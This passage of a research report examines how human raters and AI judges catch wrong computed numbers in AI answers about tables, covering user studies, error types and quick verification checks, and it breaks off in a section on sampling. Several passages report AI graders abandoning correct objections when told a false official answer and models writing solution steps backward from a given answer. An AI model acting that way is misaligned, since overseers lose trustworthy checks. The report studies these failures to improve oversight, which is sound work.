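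Some students in Study 1 had to wait four seconds for each result, which might have given them time to make their own estimate, but the delay made no detectable difference to how suspicious they were.

Study 3 offered a $5 gift card to each of 12 students drawn at random from the top 15% of performers. Students who could win one averaged 16.63 on the numeracy questions, compared with 14.44 in the two earlier studies, so they seem to have tried harder. But they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator. Over the four problems, students showed suspicion 41% of the times they saw a wrong result, compared with 37% in Study 2.

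The result was mixed, since suspicion doubled on the division problem but fell by a third on −9 × −7. The students with and without a prize also came from separate studies, and most of those without one attended a different university, so the higher scores may not be due to the prize alone. The prize was small, averaging 49 cents per student. It rewarded correct answers in general and gave students no particular reason to suspect the calculator.

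### How far students resemble raters

A rater has more reason for doubt than these students had. The students were using calculators, which are almost always right, and were trying to answer questions, not to find errors. A rater knows that models make mistakes, and looking for those mistakes is part of the job.

On the other hand, the students' calculations were much easier to check. Each had a single step, and both numbers were on the screen, so nobody had to find cells in a table. The students had also typed the numbers themselves, whereas a rater may never have looked at the cells that the model used. Students did a short session for course credit, while raters may judge answers for hours, often for a fixed payment per answer.

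Neither 7% nor 21% is therefore a good estimate of how many wrong numbers raters catch. But raters probably also pay little attention to a wrong number if it is plausible, and errors in computed values often are. A 15% error in the growth of total sales would turn the true 11.67% into 13.4%. Two of the easiest formula errors give results closer to the true value: dividing by the 2025 total gives 10.4%, and averaging the four regional growth rates gives 12.8%. None of these would seem absurd to a reader. An error of 120% would give 25.7%, which a rater who knows the company well might doubt, but someone seeing the company for the first time has nothing to compare it with.

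Students who had been suspicious of the calculator on one occasion kept using it as often as before. If raters behave the same way, finding one wrong number in a model's answers may not make them check the next number.

### What people say and what they do

People who use AI for calculations often say they check the results. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, asked 16 people about their habits before a study of spreadsheet software. Twelve were graduate students and the other four worked in financial analysis. Eleven of the 16 (69%) said they double-check AI calculations by hand, and 12 (75%) worried about missing errors they would have caught doing the work themselves.

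The participants then used PISTA, an AI agent that edits Excel spreadsheets one step at a time. For each step, PISTA can show the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. Only six of the 16 participants (38%) used this display, though 15 used a feature for going back and trying a different approach. This shows that people who say they check calculations may not use a tool designed for that purpose, even when researchers are recording the screen. It doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, because participants could also check a calculation by clicking on a cell or working it out separately.

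Surveys can also compare people's belief in AI answers with the accuracy of those answers. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people at a German campus four problems, from "What is 20% of 150?" to maximising a profit under constraints. The largest gap between the share of answers people believed correct and the share that were correct was 80.8 percentage points. With so few people, all from one campus community, this figure is only rough. In the same survey, 16 of the 23 said that they use AI to check whether something is correct, so some people who say they checked an answer may have asked a model to do it.

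A better way to find out is to record what people open and click on. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* with 22 people, most of whom used AI tools daily and had experience with data charts. They read an article about the film industry, based on a table of 1,724 films, and chose which claims to check. FYI, a browser extension, gave them four tools: an automatic checker that returned a verdict, an AI chat that could run calculations, the table itself, and a chart builder that could calculate averages and counts.

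The researchers identified three ways of working. Nine people usually got a verdict from the AI first, then confirmed it with a chart or the table. Six started with the data and used the AI as a supplement, and four used the AI and the data at the same time. Many switched approaches from one claim to the next.

| Tool | Claims it was used for, out of 156 |
|---|---|
| Chart builder | 105 (67%) |
| AI chat | 91 (58%) |
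| Automatic checker | 90 (58%) |
| Table | 45 (29%) |

Participants opened the table for fewer than a third of the claims, although 21 of the 22 used it at some point. Table use understates how much they checked, because they could only search, sort and filter the table. Anyone who wanted an average had to use the chart builder or the AI. Charting average ratings by genre is a form of recomputing, because the chart builder calculates the averages from the source data. Participants opened the chart builder 55 times after the automatic checker had finished. A few, however, compared one AI tool with the other instead of going back to the data.

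This checking improved the verdicts only slightly. The article contained six claims that Thinh and colleagues had written to be true, misleading or impossible to settle from the table. Over 79 verdicts on these claims, the automatic checker agreed with the researchers 71% of the time, and the participants did so 76% of the time. On misleading claims, the checker was right in 12 of 29 cases and the participants in 15. Participants still rated their confidence at an average of 6.3 out of 7 for "misleading" verdicts and 6.6 for "verified" ones.

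Most of the mistakes came from a claim whose number was right. Dramas did have the highest average rating, but the article concluded from this that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. Someone who recalculates the average will confirm it and may then accept the whole sentence.

The FYI study also probably shows more checking than ordinary use would. Thinh and colleagues asked people to check facts, trained them for 20 minutes and had them think aloud with a researcher on the call. Even if these 22 people turned to the data for most claims, a rater working alone might not.

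### Paid workers and computed claims

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) reports the nearest thing to a direct test of paid workers. Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk used Google Sheets to check the numerical claims in an article from the news site FiveThirtyEight, and another 50 checked the same article with AggChecker, a program that helps people test such claims against the data. The researchers chose an article with a very small data set so that workers could check claims just by counting entries.

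The workers with spreadsheets didn't find any of the wrong claims in the article. They did better when they had to check only a paragraph, but still far worse than the workers with AggChecker. We can't tell from the score of zero whether they miscounted or didn't count at all, but asking them to verify the claims and giving them the data wasn't enough for them to find the errors in the article.

The basketball raters caught about 91% of wrong numbers. They came from the same online marketplace, but they had passed a test, earned $8 per text and followed a detailed protocol. The contrast suggests that selection, pay and a clear procedure matter a lot, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which matters most.

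People wrote the FiveThirtyEight article, so its readers had no AI answer to judge. There seems to be no published experiment that recorded which paid raters recalculated the computed values in AI answers they were judging. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run, but it would need answers with known errors in sums, shares and growth rates, raters working under their usual instructions and pay, and a log of when they opened the table or a calculator. Until someone runs it, any figure for how often raters recompute is a guess based on students, volunteers or workers doing slightly different tasks.

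### Is a check worth the effort?

One explanation for all this is that people check an AI's answer only when they expect the benefit to be worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies this idea from behavioural economics to over-reliance (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong). Someone with an AI's answer can do the task independently, verify the answer or simply accept it, and the first two take effort.

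A simple inequality captures the idea. Let p be the chance, in the person's own estimation, that the answer is wrong, g what the person would gain by finding the error, and c the cost of checking. The person checks if

p × g > c

If a check takes two minutes and one number in 20 is wrong, a rater who checks everything spends an average of 40 minutes for each error found. If one in 100 is wrong, that rises to 200 minutes. People therefore have less reason to check a better model, so its remaining errors are more likely to get through. Finding an error may also benefit the rater only a little, even if it benefits the developer a lot. A rater paid a fixed amount per answer earns less per hour by checking, and may get nothing for finding an error unless somebody audits the work.

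Several of the results above fit this account. The workers with spreadsheets did better on a paragraph, which is a smaller job, than on a whole article. One of the FYI participants found building charts "too much of a mental task" and relied on the AI tools instead. The account can also explain why the prize in the calculator experiment didn't make students much more suspicious, even though it raised the reward for correct answers. Students who believed that the calculator was always right would have put p close to zero, and then even a large prize gives no reason to check.

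That reply also shows a weakness in the account. Both p and g are in the person's head, so a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by assuming suitable values for them. Changing how much effort checking takes is a more informative test. Earlier experiments had found that showing people an AI's explanation didn't reduce over-reliance, and the 2022 paper suggests this was because the explanations hadn't made the task any easier to check. If a display does make checking easier, people should check more and accept fewer wrong answers.

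### Displays that make checking cheaper

The simplest such display shows where a number came from. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues built one called SymGen (*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, 2023). The model writes a reference to a table cell, such as the one holding a player's points, instead of the number itself, and a program fills in the value. When a reader moves the cursor over the number, a label appears and the cell is highlighted in the table.

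The researchers tested it on 60 workers from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants. Each worker judged four summaries of basketball games, two with links and two without, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, made by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most two. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37, and the label showed that the 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

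Workers took 1.98 minutes per summary with links and 2.50 without, a saving of about 20%. With links, they were also slightly more confident (4.63 against 4.44 on a five-point scale) and found the task easier (4.14 against 3.63), but they were no better at telling which summaries contained an error.

This only partly tests the cost-benefit account, since the workers couldn't choose whether to judge the summary, and the bonus gave them a reason to look carefully. Two minutes is also short for a text full of numbers, so many workers probably checked only some of them, with or without links. All of the planted errors were in printed values. SymGen can also handle computed values, such as a half-time score, by adding the points from two quarters and keeping the links to both cells. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues didn't test whether those links help people find a wrong sum.

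PISTA comes closer to letting users check computed values, because it shows formulas. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can read the formula instead of inspecting the cells. Sabouri and colleagues compared PISTA with a version of the same agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each of the 16 participants used both, on two tasks that a financial analyst had judged equally difficult.

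Participants understood more of what the agent had done when they used PISTA. Their spoken explanations of its work contained an average of 4.38 relevant points, such as a formula or the reason for a change, compared with 2.94 for the other version. They also found slightly more problems, 2.12 per session against 1.75, but completed nearly the same share of the task requirements, 53% with PISTA and 50% without it. The study had only 16 participants and their results varied widely, so it could have missed a moderate improvement, but it doesn't show a large one.

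Trust increased more clearly. Participants repeatedly said they trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step. One said that, as a result, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues think it is good when trust grows through checking, and it may be, if the checking finds the errors. But people can also feel reassured because they can check, and then not do it. In that case the display makes checking easier but also lowers the person's estimate of the chance of an error, so p × g may fall as quickly as c.

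Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the kind of display matters. They had 162 Prolific workers judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

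Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, from which it is possible to estimate the detection rate. If b is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then

b = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6

and the detection rate is 1 − b. The 0.6 is twice the share of wrong answers.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
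| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate (estimated) | 73.7% | 80.7% | 40.5% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimated) | 9.1% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy are small and not statistically significant, but the groups differed greatly in the share of wrong answers they caught. The group with AI explanations caught only about four in ten, compared with nearly three quarters for the group with the full article. Its overall score still looked respectable because 70% of the answers were correct, so a person who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. A project that measures its raters by overall accuracy could easily miss this problem, especially with a model that is right 95% of the time.

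The three paragraphs worked better. People were faster than with the full article and caught at least as many errors, although they rejected more correct answers, probably because the paragraphs didn't always contain everything they needed. With the paragraphs, people judged the evidence themselves instead of being given a judgement, as they were with the explanation. The explanation was also biased, because Irons and colleagues had told the AI to justify the answer, but they told the workers that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. An explanation that argued both sides might have done less harm.

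These answers were in words and involved no arithmetic, but the results depended on how much of the article an answer drew on. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the display made no difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were less accurate with the AI explanation than with the full article, and more inclined to accept the answer. A computed value is like a summary in that checking it means bringing together information from several places. Irons and colleagues removed the responses of people who hadn't opened the material, so the figures show how well people check with each display but not how many would choose to check.

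Even a plain link can make a claim more convincing. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated ten true statements from an AI's analysis of data, with or without citations to the analysis behind them. They tended to rate the statements as more accurate when they came with citations. That helps when statements are true, but people also need to become more doubtful of false ones.

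How much a link helps readers catch a false statement depends on where the mistake is. In a second experiment, the same researchers planted two kinds of error. In one, the code calculated the right result but the AI misreported it, so a reader could find the error by comparing the sentence with the output. In the other, the code left out a filter, for example by counting every record when the claim was about only some of them. Because the sentence then matches the output, a link to the result does little to help the reader notice the missing step.

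## How do mistakes in intermediate steps escape detection?

A model can misread a cell, leave out a row or choose the wrong denominator, then do the rest of the calculation correctly and still get a wrong answer. Even strong models get table questions wrong often enough for this to matter. In *MERIT*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash questions about pictures of financial tables. The three models answered between 85.6% and 88.6% correctly, so a rater would find about one wrong answer in every eight.

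### Four wrong answers with correct arithmetic

The right answer to "How much did total sales grow?" is 11.7%. Each line below contains one mistake.

| Mistake | Written calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the four regional rates | (15.6 − 5.4 + 19.7 + 21.3) ÷ 4 | 12.8% |
| Dividing by the 2025 total | 14.0 ÷ 134.0 | 10.4% |
| Leaving out West | (112.9 − 102.6) ÷ 102.6 | 10.0% |
| Reading North's 55.7 as 57.5 and adding up the column again | (135.8 − 120.0) ÷ 120.0 | 13.2% |

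The arithmetic is correct as written in all four calculations, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will approve them. The answers also look plausible because they all lie between the growth rates of the slowest region (−5.4%) and the fastest (21.3%), as growth in the total must.

Looking up the numbers won't expose the wrong denominator or the unweighted average, because 14.0, 134.0 and the four regional rates are all correct. Checking the formula won't expose the misread cell, because the formula is right, so the rater has to compare the numbers with the page.

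The missing region is harder to find, because 102.6 and 112.9 appear nowhere in the table. A rater has to work out that each is the sum of three regions instead of four. The model also left the region out of both years, so most of the error cancels, and the growth rate is less than two percentage points too low. Mistakes that a model makes consistently are harder to notice than mistakes it makes once. If the model had left West out of 2025 alone, sales would seem to have fallen by 5.9%, and a reader would probably question that, since three of the four regions grew.

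### Answers that leave out the steps

A rater who sees only "Total sales grew 12.8%" can't tell that the model got this figure by averaging four rates. Often the model has written out its steps but the rater can't see them, while some models skip the steps altogether when a question arrives as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared how models answer the same questions as text and as images. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer when it received text and 32 when it received an image, which is about the length of "Total sales grew 11.7% in 2025." Pixtral's average fell from 115 characters to 22.

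Calculation errors made up a larger share of the mistakes with images than with text, while the shares of reasoning errors and wrongly recalled facts hardly changed. We would expect this pattern from a model that tries to produce a result in one go. Training the models to write out their reasoning for images closed much of the gap in accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, and larger ones usually reason at length before they answer. Still, a rater who sees a number without any working can't assume that the working exists.

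### Correct steps from wrong inputs

Written steps help only if somebody compares them with the table. Suppose the answer is "Sales rose from 120.0 to 135.8 million, an increase of 15.8 million, or 13.2%." The subtraction and the division are correct, but the 135.8 comes from a misread cell. A rater will notice the error by looking at the Total row, but not by redoing the arithmetic.

Jiang and colleagues tested a model on Chen and colleagues' questions about company reports. It answered 57.8% correctly when given the tables as pictures. When the researchers supplied the facts needed for each answer, so that the model only had to reason and calculate, accuracy rose to 79.8%. Just over half of the wrong answers were therefore due to mistakes in finding and reading the inputs.

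A second version of the model used an image-processing component trained to read documents. Its accuracy was 72.2% without the supplied facts and 79.6% with them. Only about a quarter of its wrong answers depended on the inputs. Better reading made input mistakes rarer, but both versions still got about one answer in five wrong when given the right facts.

Studies that sort wrong answers by cause disagree about which kind is more common. Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify the mistakes of Qwen3-VL-8B. Leaving aside mistakes about the colour of cells, which they tested separately, there were 322:

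- In 57, the model misread or missed the content of a cell.
- In 27, it took a value from the wrong row or column.
- In 199, it had the right evidence but calculated, compared or inferred wrongly.
- In the remaining 39, it misunderstood the question.

*CoReTab* (2026) found nearly the reverse. Of 100 wrong answers to table questions, 72 came from extracting the wrong cell content and 22 from faulty arithmetic logic. The extraction errors were mostly due to small text or an awkward layout. The model in *CoReTab* writes code for its calculations, which probably explains part of the difference.

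The amount of calculation also matters. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) analysed how models lost points in astronomy exams. They lost few points to calculation errors in the theory exams. In the data-analysis exams, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most points by misreading images and plots, but Gemini lost just as many to calculation errors, because the problems had long tables and required many computed values. A rater who checks only the inputs, or only the arithmetic, will therefore miss a good share of wrong numbers.

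### Right numbers attached to the wrong thing

A model can copy a number perfectly and still attach it to the wrong year, unit or group of people. Smink (2026), in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, a master's thesis from Delft, collected examples from a model with 7 billion parameters. One involves a table of balances in millions:

| | 2014 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, 1 January | 1,701 | 1,573 |
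| Balance, 31 December | 1,171 | 1,701 |

The model gave the balance on 31 December 2014 as 1,701 million, but the correct figure is 1,171 million. A rater who searches the 2014 column for 1,701 will find it in the row for 1 January, because each year opens with the previous year's closing balance. To catch the mistake, the rater has to check the row label as well as the column label.

In another example, an article reported that 55 bills sponsored by Democrats made up 16% of the bills passed by the House, and that 24 of the 55 were substantive. The model wrote that only 16% of the 55 were substantive, when the true share is 44%. Both the 16% and the 55 appear in the same sentence of the article.

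Correct arithmetic can make a mistake in an intermediate step more convincing. The model was checking a claim that police in the US shot and killed nearly 1,000 people between April 2020 and April 2021. One source gave 1,021 deaths for 2020. Another gave 73 police officers shot dead in 2021 and roughly sixteen times as many civilians killed by police. The model multiplied 73 by 16 to get 1,168, then added 1,021 to get 2,189 for the period. Both calculations are correct, but the total covers all of 2020 and 2021, about twice as long as the period in the claim.

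A human annotator read 79 of the model's reasoning records for Smink. In 41 financial questions, again from Chen and colleagues' collection, 11 records had a number attached to the wrong thing, and in nine of those the mistake contributed to a wrong answer. In 38 fact checks, 17 records had this mistake, but it contributed to a wrong verdict in only six. Eight of the 19 correct verdicts were based on reasoning that contained it. The difference probably comes from the form of the answer. A financial answer is usually a number, which changes when an input changes. A fact check has only three possible verdicts (true, false or conflicting), so the verdict often stays the same. The sample and the model are both small, so these counts don't show how often current models make the mistake.

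The thesis itself uses a wrong denominator. In a version of the fact checks with better evidence, eight of the 23 correct verdicts had a number attached to the wrong thing. The thesis gives this share as 53.3%, but it is 34.8%. The printed figure is eight divided by 15, the number of *incorrect* verdicts. The error is easy to miss because the division is correct and both counts are in the same table.

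Rankings can cause similar confusion when they don't state what they measure. "North grew most" is true if it refers to the amount, since sales rose by 7.5 million in North, compared with 4.5 million in East and 3.7 million in West. But West grew at the highest rate. If someone asks which region grew fastest, a model might subtract correctly in all four rows, sort the results correctly and name North. A rater who checked only the arithmetic would find no mistake. To catch the error, the rater has to reread the question and notice that "fastest" refers to a rate.

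### Mistakes that cancel

Suppose the model reads North's 2025 sales as 56.7 instead of 55.7, and South's as 28.8 instead of 29.8. One error adds a million and the other subtracts a million, so the regions still add up to 134.0.

| | Correct | With both misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales, 2025 | 134.0 million | 134.0 million |
| Growth of the total | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Growth of North | 15.6% | 17.6% |
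| Growth of South | −5.4% | −8.6% |

A rater who recomputes the growth of the total will confirm it, and comparing the sum of the regions with the Total row won't reveal the mistake either. But if the answer also discusses the regions, it overstates South's decline by more than half, which would badly mislead anyone deciding what to do about South.

Mistakes about units can cancel too. If the model reads the whole table as being in thousands instead of millions, it still calculates growth of 11.7%, because the unit drops out of the division. The mistake becomes visible if the answer gives the increase as 14,000 instead of 14 million.

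In other cases the errors don't cancel, but a later step discards the part of the number that was wrong. A vaguer final statement can hide more mistakes in this way. For example, "North had the highest sales in 2025" holds for any reading of North's cell above 29.8. All four wrong growth rates in the first table also support the statement that total sales grew by more than 10%, even the one calculated without West, which is 10.04% before rounding.

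In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a physics example of an intermediate mistake that did not change the final answer. A model had to count how many values in a series were below 14. It wrongly concluded that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

They examined 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to 79 difficult physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. Most of these errors did little harm. Eight were in attempts that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions, including the one about the series, reached the right answer without a valid argument for it.

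A later step can also turn an absurd number into a reasonable one. In one of Smink's examples, an investment grew from 100 to 214, and the model calculated the return as (214 ÷ 100) − 1. It gave the quotient as 1.214 instead of 2.14, then correctly subtracted 1 to get a return of 21.4%. That is an ordinary return, but the right answer is 114%. The thesis's note correcting the model gives the right return but misstates 214 ÷ 100 as 0.214.

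### Answers within the tolerance

Tests of AI models often accept any number close enough to the right one, which lets some faulty calculations through. MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models calculate medical quantities from patient notes, accepts answers within 5% of the reference. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed it by separately checking the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. When an answer had to pass all four checks to count as correct, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

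One of the answers that the original test accepted concerns a patient with very high blood sugar. Sugar affects the measured level of sodium in the blood, so doctors correct for it. The patient's sodium was 127 and the glucose 527, and the formula named in the question gives

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.248

The model calculated

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432

The model took both values from the note correctly, and its arithmetic is right. But it used a coefficient of 0.016 instead of 0.024 and did not subtract 100. The wrong coefficient alone would have given 133.832, and the missing subtraction alone 139.648. The first mistake lowers the result and the second raises it, so the model's answer was closer to the right one than it would have been with either mistake alone.

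The test accepted anything from 130.39 to 144.11. That range is generous because the 5% tolerance applies to the whole sodium level, most of which was already in the patient's note. The model only had to calculate the correction, which should have been 10.248. It got 8.432, which is 18% too small, and even a correction a third of the right size would have passed. Similarly, misreading 55.7 as 57.5 in the sales table makes the 2025 total 1.3% too high, well within a 5% tolerance, but makes the growth rate about 13% too high.

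It is hard to tell how much of the fall in GPT-4o's score comes from faulty steps. If all of it did, about 30% of the answers that the original test accepted would have contained a faulty step. But Wang and colleagues also tightened the tolerance, to ±0.005 for an answer with two decimal places, so careless rounding could fail an answer reached by a sound method. The stricter tolerance may have mattered less than it seems, because the judge was another language model instructed to accept reasonable rounding.

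### Steps that did not produce the number

A model may not have reached its result through the steps it shows, even when those steps are complete. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted correct answers with flawed reasoning into six types. In one type, "Miracle Steps", the model completes a crucial step or reaches the answer in a way that human readers couldn't connect to the work before it.

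Models can also start from an answer and write steps that lead to it. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro do this to produce training examples. They gave it a table, a question and the correct answer, and told it to write a solution that seemed to come from the table image alone. GPT-5.5 then checked the cells, the calculations and the final answer, and accepted 8,025 of 10,000 solutions. About one in five therefore failed, even though a strong model had written them and had been given the answer. The rejected solutions mostly cited cells that didn't match the table, contained invalid calculations or ended in a different answer.

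A mistake can escape detection when the steps look sound and the rater assumes that the result follows from them. For example, a model might divide by the wrong total and then write "Total sales grew from 120.0 to 134.0 million, or 10.4%." Both sales figures are correct and are the right ones for calculating growth, so a rater who only looks them up in the Total row will approve the wrong percentage. The rater has to do the division to catch the error. A rater who only has to decide whether a number is correct doesn't need to know how the model found it, but does need to check that the inputs match the table, the formula is right and the arithmetic is correct.

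### What outcome checks and step checks catch

In an outcome check, the rater compares the final number with the correct one, which they have calculated or been given as a reference. In a step check, the rater goes through the working, using either the written answer alone or the table as well.

| Mistake | Outcome check | Step check without the table | Step check with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
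| Dividing by the 2025 total (10.4%) | Catches it | Catches it if the rater knows the formula | Catches it if the rater knows the formula |
| Leaving out West (10.0%) | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if the rater notices the missing row |
| Reading 55.7 as 57.5 (13.2%) | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Reading North as 56.7 and South as 28.8 (11.7%) | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

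Checking only the final answer is a surprisingly good way to tell whether a solution contains an error. In the physics collection, 107 of the 237 solutions contained an error, and 83 of those ended in a wrong answer. Comparing final answers would therefore catch 78% of the flawed solutions and never reject a sound one. Yeadon and colleagues also had eight AI models read the solutions without knowing the right answers. On average, the models flagged 62% of the flawed solutions and 34% of the sound ones. The most accurate model, Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones.

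Checking a final answer is only as reliable as the reference answer used. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically unsound. Wang and colleagues discarded 108 of the 1,048 cases in MedCalc-Bench. In one group of cases with negative answers, the upper and lower limits of the accepted range were swapped, so the test rejected every answer, including the correct ones.

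Checking each step can show what went wrong, but people agree less about steps than about final answers. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They picked the same step as the first error only 43% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop on 46 medical answers, where experts and non-experts agreed on 91.3% of the final answers but only 66.6% of the calculations.

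Dividing the work into smaller judgements may help. In *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the checking of a claim about a table into matching its terms to the table's labels, extracting the values and calculating. They trained small models on 350 examples worked out this way, and one model's accuracy on claims about finance rose from 63% to 86%. Some of that gain may come from practice on similar claims. The same division would suit a human rater, because it makes the comparison with the table a separate task.

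A check of the steps can also unintentionally become a check of the final answer. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the eight models the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models caught rose by 30 percentage points. The models got no better at finding errors in solutions with right answers, even though the instructions included a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

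The researchers then gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and told them that each wrong answer was the official one. The models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact faulty step without help. In 98 of those cases, the model accepted the solution when told that the wrong answer was correct.

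When a false official answer contradicted a correct solution, the share of solutions that the models flagged as wrong rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a correct intermediate step instead of the final answer.

Smink's results fit this pattern. The human annotator found numbers attached to the wrong thing about as often behind correct verdicts (42% of cases) as behind incorrect ones (47%). A language model with access to the right verdicts reported this error in 5% of the records with correct verdicts and 42% of those with incorrect ones. It seems to have checked thoroughly for mistakes only when the recorded verdict differed from the right one.

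A checker who recomputes the answer can overlook mistakes in the steps, just like one who is given the answer. In an example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a model grading a student's solution solved the problem from scratch, got the same result and gave credit for the reasoning, although the steps were in a scrambled order. All these checkers were AI models, and people may behave differently. But a rater who has just calculated 11.7% and sees 11.7% in the answer has little reason to look at the regional figures, where the misreadings of North and South would be.

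A project that needs judgements of the steps could collect them before showing the rater a reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tried this order with their eight models, which gave a verdict before seeing the correct answer and could then revise the verdict. They identified the first faulty step in 42% of the flawed solutions, compared with 38% when they had the answer from the start and 26% when they never saw it. Seeing the answer also led the models to withdraw some correct objections to solutions that reached the right result by faulty steps.

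## How much does a rater need to recompute, and when is a mismatch an error?

A rater can reject all four wrong growth rates from the sales table (12.8%, 10.4%, 10.0% and 13.2%) with one multiplication each. Other shortcuts catch fewer, and one catches none. When a rater does recompute a figure and gets a different result, the model isn't always wrong.

### Cheap checks and what they miss

The quickest way to test a growth rate is to apply it to the starting value. If total sales had grown 12.8% from 120.0 million, they would have reached 120.0 × 1.128 = 135.4 million. The Total row shows 134.0 million, so the rate is wrong. A rater can do a rough check without a calculator. Since 12% of 120 is 14.4 and sales rose by 14.0, growth must be slightly under 12%. Shares can be checked the same way, by multiplying the share by the whole, which should equal the part.

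Multiplying back works only if the rater takes both totals from the page. The 13.2% would pass the check if the rater used the model's wrong total of 135.8 million.

Adding up a column and comparing it with the printed total tests whether the model read the cells correctly. If an answer lists North's 2025 sales as 57.5 instead of 55.7, its four regional figures add up to 135.8 instead of 134.0. The size of the gap is a clue to the cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes a number by nine times the difference between them, in units of the smaller place. The 5 and the 7 differ by two, so swapping them changes the number by 18 tenths, or 1.8. A gap that is a multiple of nine, counted here in tenths, doesn't prove that the model swapped two digits, but it's a good reason to check for a swap first.

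A very small mismatch may not be an error. If a company rounds four regional figures and their total separately to one decimal place, the sum of the rounded regional figures can differ from the rounded total by as much as 0.2.

A range check tests whether a number is possible. Growth in total sales has to lie between the lowest and highest regional rates, −5.4% and 21.3%, so a claim of 25.7% fails, but all four wrong rates pass. The check saves work only if someone has already calculated the regional rates, because calculating them takes four divisions and calculating the total's growth takes one.

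Casting out nines is an old check on whole-number arithmetic. The rater adds up the digits of each number, then the digits of the result, and so on until one digit is left. This preserves the remainder after division by nine, because every power of ten is one more than a multiple of nine. The regions' 2025 sales, in tenths of a million, are 557, 298, 274 and 211, which reduce to 8, 1, 4 and 4. These add up to 17, which reduces to 8, as does the total of 1,340.

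Suppose the model reads 557 as 575. The digits have the same sum, so the number still reduces to 8 and the check passes, although the column total is 1.8 million too high. The check misses any error that is a multiple of nine, which is about one in nine if errors are spread evenly. Anyone with a calculator should add the column instead.

The table shows how these checks perform on the four wrong rates and on the pair of misreadings that cancel out. It applies to answers that list the regional figures the model used.

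| Mistake | Multiplying back from the page | Adding the regions | Range check | Casting out nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the four regional rates (12.8%) | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Dividing by the 2025 total (10.4%) | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Leaving out West (10.0%) | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Reading 55.7 as 57.5 (13.2%) | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
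| Reading North as 56.7 and South as 28.8 (11.7%) | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

To catch the last mistake, the rater has to compare the regional figures with the page or check the regions' own growth rates.

Financial auditors have the same difficulty with plausibility checks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 2305* lets an auditor estimate an amount, for instance from last year's figures or a budget, and compare the estimate with the recorded amount. The PCAOB warns that offsetting factors can hide misstatements, and advises that comparisons by location or month usually work better than those for a whole company or year.

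### Checking a sample

An answer about a long report might contain 20 computed values. Recomputing them all at two minutes each would take 40 minutes, so a project may ask raters to check only some.

If m of n values are wrong and the rater checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every error is

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The numerator counts the samples that contain only correct values, and the denominator counts all possible samples.

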